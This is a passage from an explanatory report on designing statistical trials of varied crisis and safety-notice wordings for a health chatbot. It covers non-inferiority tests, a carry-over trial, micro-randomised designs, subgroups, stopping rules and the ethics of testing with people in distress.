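Here yᵢⱼ is person *i*'s response to wording *j*, and xᵢ is 1 for someone in the varied group and 0 for someone in the fixed group. β₀ is the average response in the fixed group, and β₁ is the effect of variation, which the company wants to know. The term uᵢ allows for people who respond more or less to everything, wⱼ allows for wordings that do better or worse with everyone, and eᵢⱼ covers the rest. If repetition might make some wordings less effective faster than others, the researchers should add a term that lets β₁ differ between wordings.

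For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone tapped the number, the same terms predict the log odds of a yes. Judd and colleagues used models from this family to analyse their clinicians' ratings.

### Showing that new wording is no harder to understand

If the company wants to vary the notice so that regular users keep reading it, the new wording can be slightly less clear than the old. The company can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the new wording is worse by no more than a margin set in advance.

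Researchers could show volunteers one version and then ask them which number they would use and when. Suppose 90% of people understand the old notice, and the company would tolerate a loss of up to 3 percentage points. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* uses this formula for the number of people in each group:

*n* = *f* × [πₛ(100 − πₛ) + πₑ(100 − πₑ)] ÷ (πₛ − πₑ − *d*)²

The percentages who understand the standard and experimental versions are πₛ and πₑ, and *d* is the margin. *f* depends on the risk of error the company accepts. For example, if it wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin (a one-sided alpha of 0.025) and a 90% chance of passing one that is equally clear (90% power), *f* is (1.96 + 1.28)², or about 10.5. If people understand both versions equally well, *n* is 10.5 × (900 + 900) ÷ 9, or about 2,100 people per group.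 If the new version is really one point worse, *n* rises to about 4,900.

Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to lie above the margin, which here is −3 points. Suppose 90% of the 2,100 people in the old group understood the notice, and 89.5% did in the new group. The interval would run from −2.3 to +1.3, so the new wording would pass. If only 88.5% understood the new wording, the interval would run from −3.4 to +0.4, and it would fail. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, so a company that relied on that test alone might adopt wording that is worse by more than 3 points.

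A careless trial makes non-inferiority *easier* to show. If half of the volunteers click through without reading, a real gap of five points shows up as about 2.5. The agency warns that such insensitivity can make a comparison impossible to interpret. The company can check for this by showing a deliberately vague notice to a third group of volunteers. If the trial can't detect that the vague notice is worse, its other results mean little.

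Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm. With 100,000 readers, a 3-point loss means 3,000 more people don't understand how or when to get help. The European Medicines Agency's earlier guideline says that no single rule for choosing a margin covers every situation. The company should compare each new version with the original notice. If it compared each version only with the one before it, five replacements could each lose almost 3 points and still pass.

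An acceptable average can also hide a bad message. If people understand 19 of the 20 wordings 90% of the time and the other one 75% of the time, the average falls by less than a point. With about 105 people per wording, the trial could estimate comprehension of each one to within roughly 6 points, which is enough to detect a 15-point drop but not a small one.

### The missing carry-over trial

None of these tests would show whether a repeated script makes people less willing to follow the source's later advice. Nahar and colleagues couldn't measure this because they showed all their replies in random order in one short session. A trial designed for the purpose would use volunteers who aren't in distress, and could work like this:

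1. Researchers randomly assign people to three groups and ask them to use a health chatbot for everyday questions over three weeks. On about ten occasions, the chatbot adds a safety message that isn't essential to the answer. One group always sees the same wording, another sees varied wording with the same required content, and the third gets the answers without these messages.
2. For the next week, nobody gets any messages.
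3. The same chatbot then gives everyone identical advice on something new, such as a text that claims to be from their bank. People choose what they would do, read the advice, and can change their minds. In half of the scenarios the advice is sound (call the number on your card), and in the other half it is wrong (call the number in the text). The researchers correct the wrong advice as soon as people have decided.

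Three weeks is a sensible minimum, since students in the app-store experiment were still installing more risky apps after that long. The wrong advice is necessary because a fall in compliance isn't always bad. Suppose people who saw no extra messages follow 70% of the good advice and 40% of the bad. The table shows how to interpret other possible results.

| Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Likely meaning |
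|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | People rely on the chatbot less, whether or not it is right |
| 70% | 30% | People have become better at rejecting bad advice |
| 60% | 40% | People have lost good advice and gained nothing |

The researchers could have an unfamiliar chatbot give the later advice to half of each group, to test whether any drop in following advice is specific to the original chatbot. If people who saw the fixed script follow both chatbots less, they are probably tired of being advised. If they follow only the familiar one less, they have probably lost trust in it. The researchers should wait until people have made their decisions to ask about annoyance and about the chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity, because asking earlier could raise doubts that affect those decisions.

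This trial would need about 1,840 people per group to detect a fall from 70% to 65% in how often people follow one piece of good advice, with 90% power and a two-sided test. Some people will stop using the chatbot, and those who most dislike the script may leave first, so the researchers should invite everyone back by email and keep them in their original groups for the analysis. They should also report how many people in each group stopped using the chatbot, since people who leave because of a script could miss later advice.

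### Randomising every message

A company can study immediate effects with fewer people by randomising each message instead of each person. In a micro-randomised trial, software picks a wording at random every time a message is due, and researchers measure what the person does next. If 200 people each get 30 messages, the trial includes 6,000 randomised messages. The researchers can see whether a new design still attracts attention at the thirtieth message. Their analysis has to allow for differences between people, because responses from the same person aren't independent.

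This method suits frequent messages, such as reminders to take a break, but not crisis notices, which most people see rarely or never. It is also a weak test of carry-over. Researchers can estimate whether the wording of one message affects the response to the next, but everybody gets a mixture of wordings, so nobody sees the same script for weeks. A combined design would solve this by assigning each person to fixed or varied wording for the whole trial and randomising something else each time, such as when the message appears.

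### Subgroups and stopping rules

New wording could help most people but confuse some. An idiom such as "when you hit rock bottom" may puzzle someone who learned English as an adult. If such readers made up a tenth of the trial and their comprehension rate fell by 10 percentage points, that would lower the overall rate by only one point. Before the trial, the company should choose a few important groups to test separately and recruit enough people from each. Each group would need about 2,100 people per version for the same non-inferiority test.

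Searching many subgroups after a test is likely to turn up differences that are due to chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a difference between the effects in two equal-sized subgroups also takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

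The company also needs to decide in advance when to stop the test. If even one user sees a wrong number, it should switch everyone back to the fixed notice while it investigates. It needs a separate rule for stopping based on how people respond, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one makes false positives more likely. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. A standard solution is to require much stronger evidence at early checks. An independent committee can review the results, and should be willing to stop the test on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

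The company should also use one version of the model throughout the trial. If it has to switch, it should repeat the content checks and analyse the results from the two versions separately.

### Testing on people in distress

Volunteers who are feeling fine can show whether a notice is clear, but not whether someone in crisis will use it. The company eventually has to test the wording with people in crisis, who may be too frightened or exhausted to read a consent form.

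In such a trial, every version must contain the full required content, as in the Koko trial, where both groups saw the list of services. Withholding the helpline number from one group isn't acceptable, even though it would make the comparison more informative. For the same reason, the vague notice and the wrong advice should be tested only on volunteers who aren't in distress.

The company can ask for consent when people sign up, before any crisis, and let them opt out without losing access to the chatbot. An independent ethics board should review the plan, and people who have been suicidal should help write and choose the wordings. They may notice dismissive-sounding phrases that the company's staff miss.

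The trial should start with a small share of users, after the wording has passed the content checks and volunteer tests. A few hours after the notice appears, the company could ask whether the person contacted anyone, as Koko did, and offer the number again. It shouldn't count silence as success or failure, since someone who doesn't answer may be getting help or may be in danger.

The people who check the messages also need support. The clinicians who rated the simulated conversations for Bentley and colleagues had access to mental health support, even though no real user was at risk. Staff who read messages from a live trial will sometimes see that someone needs help immediately, so the company has to decide beforehand who will respond and how quickly.
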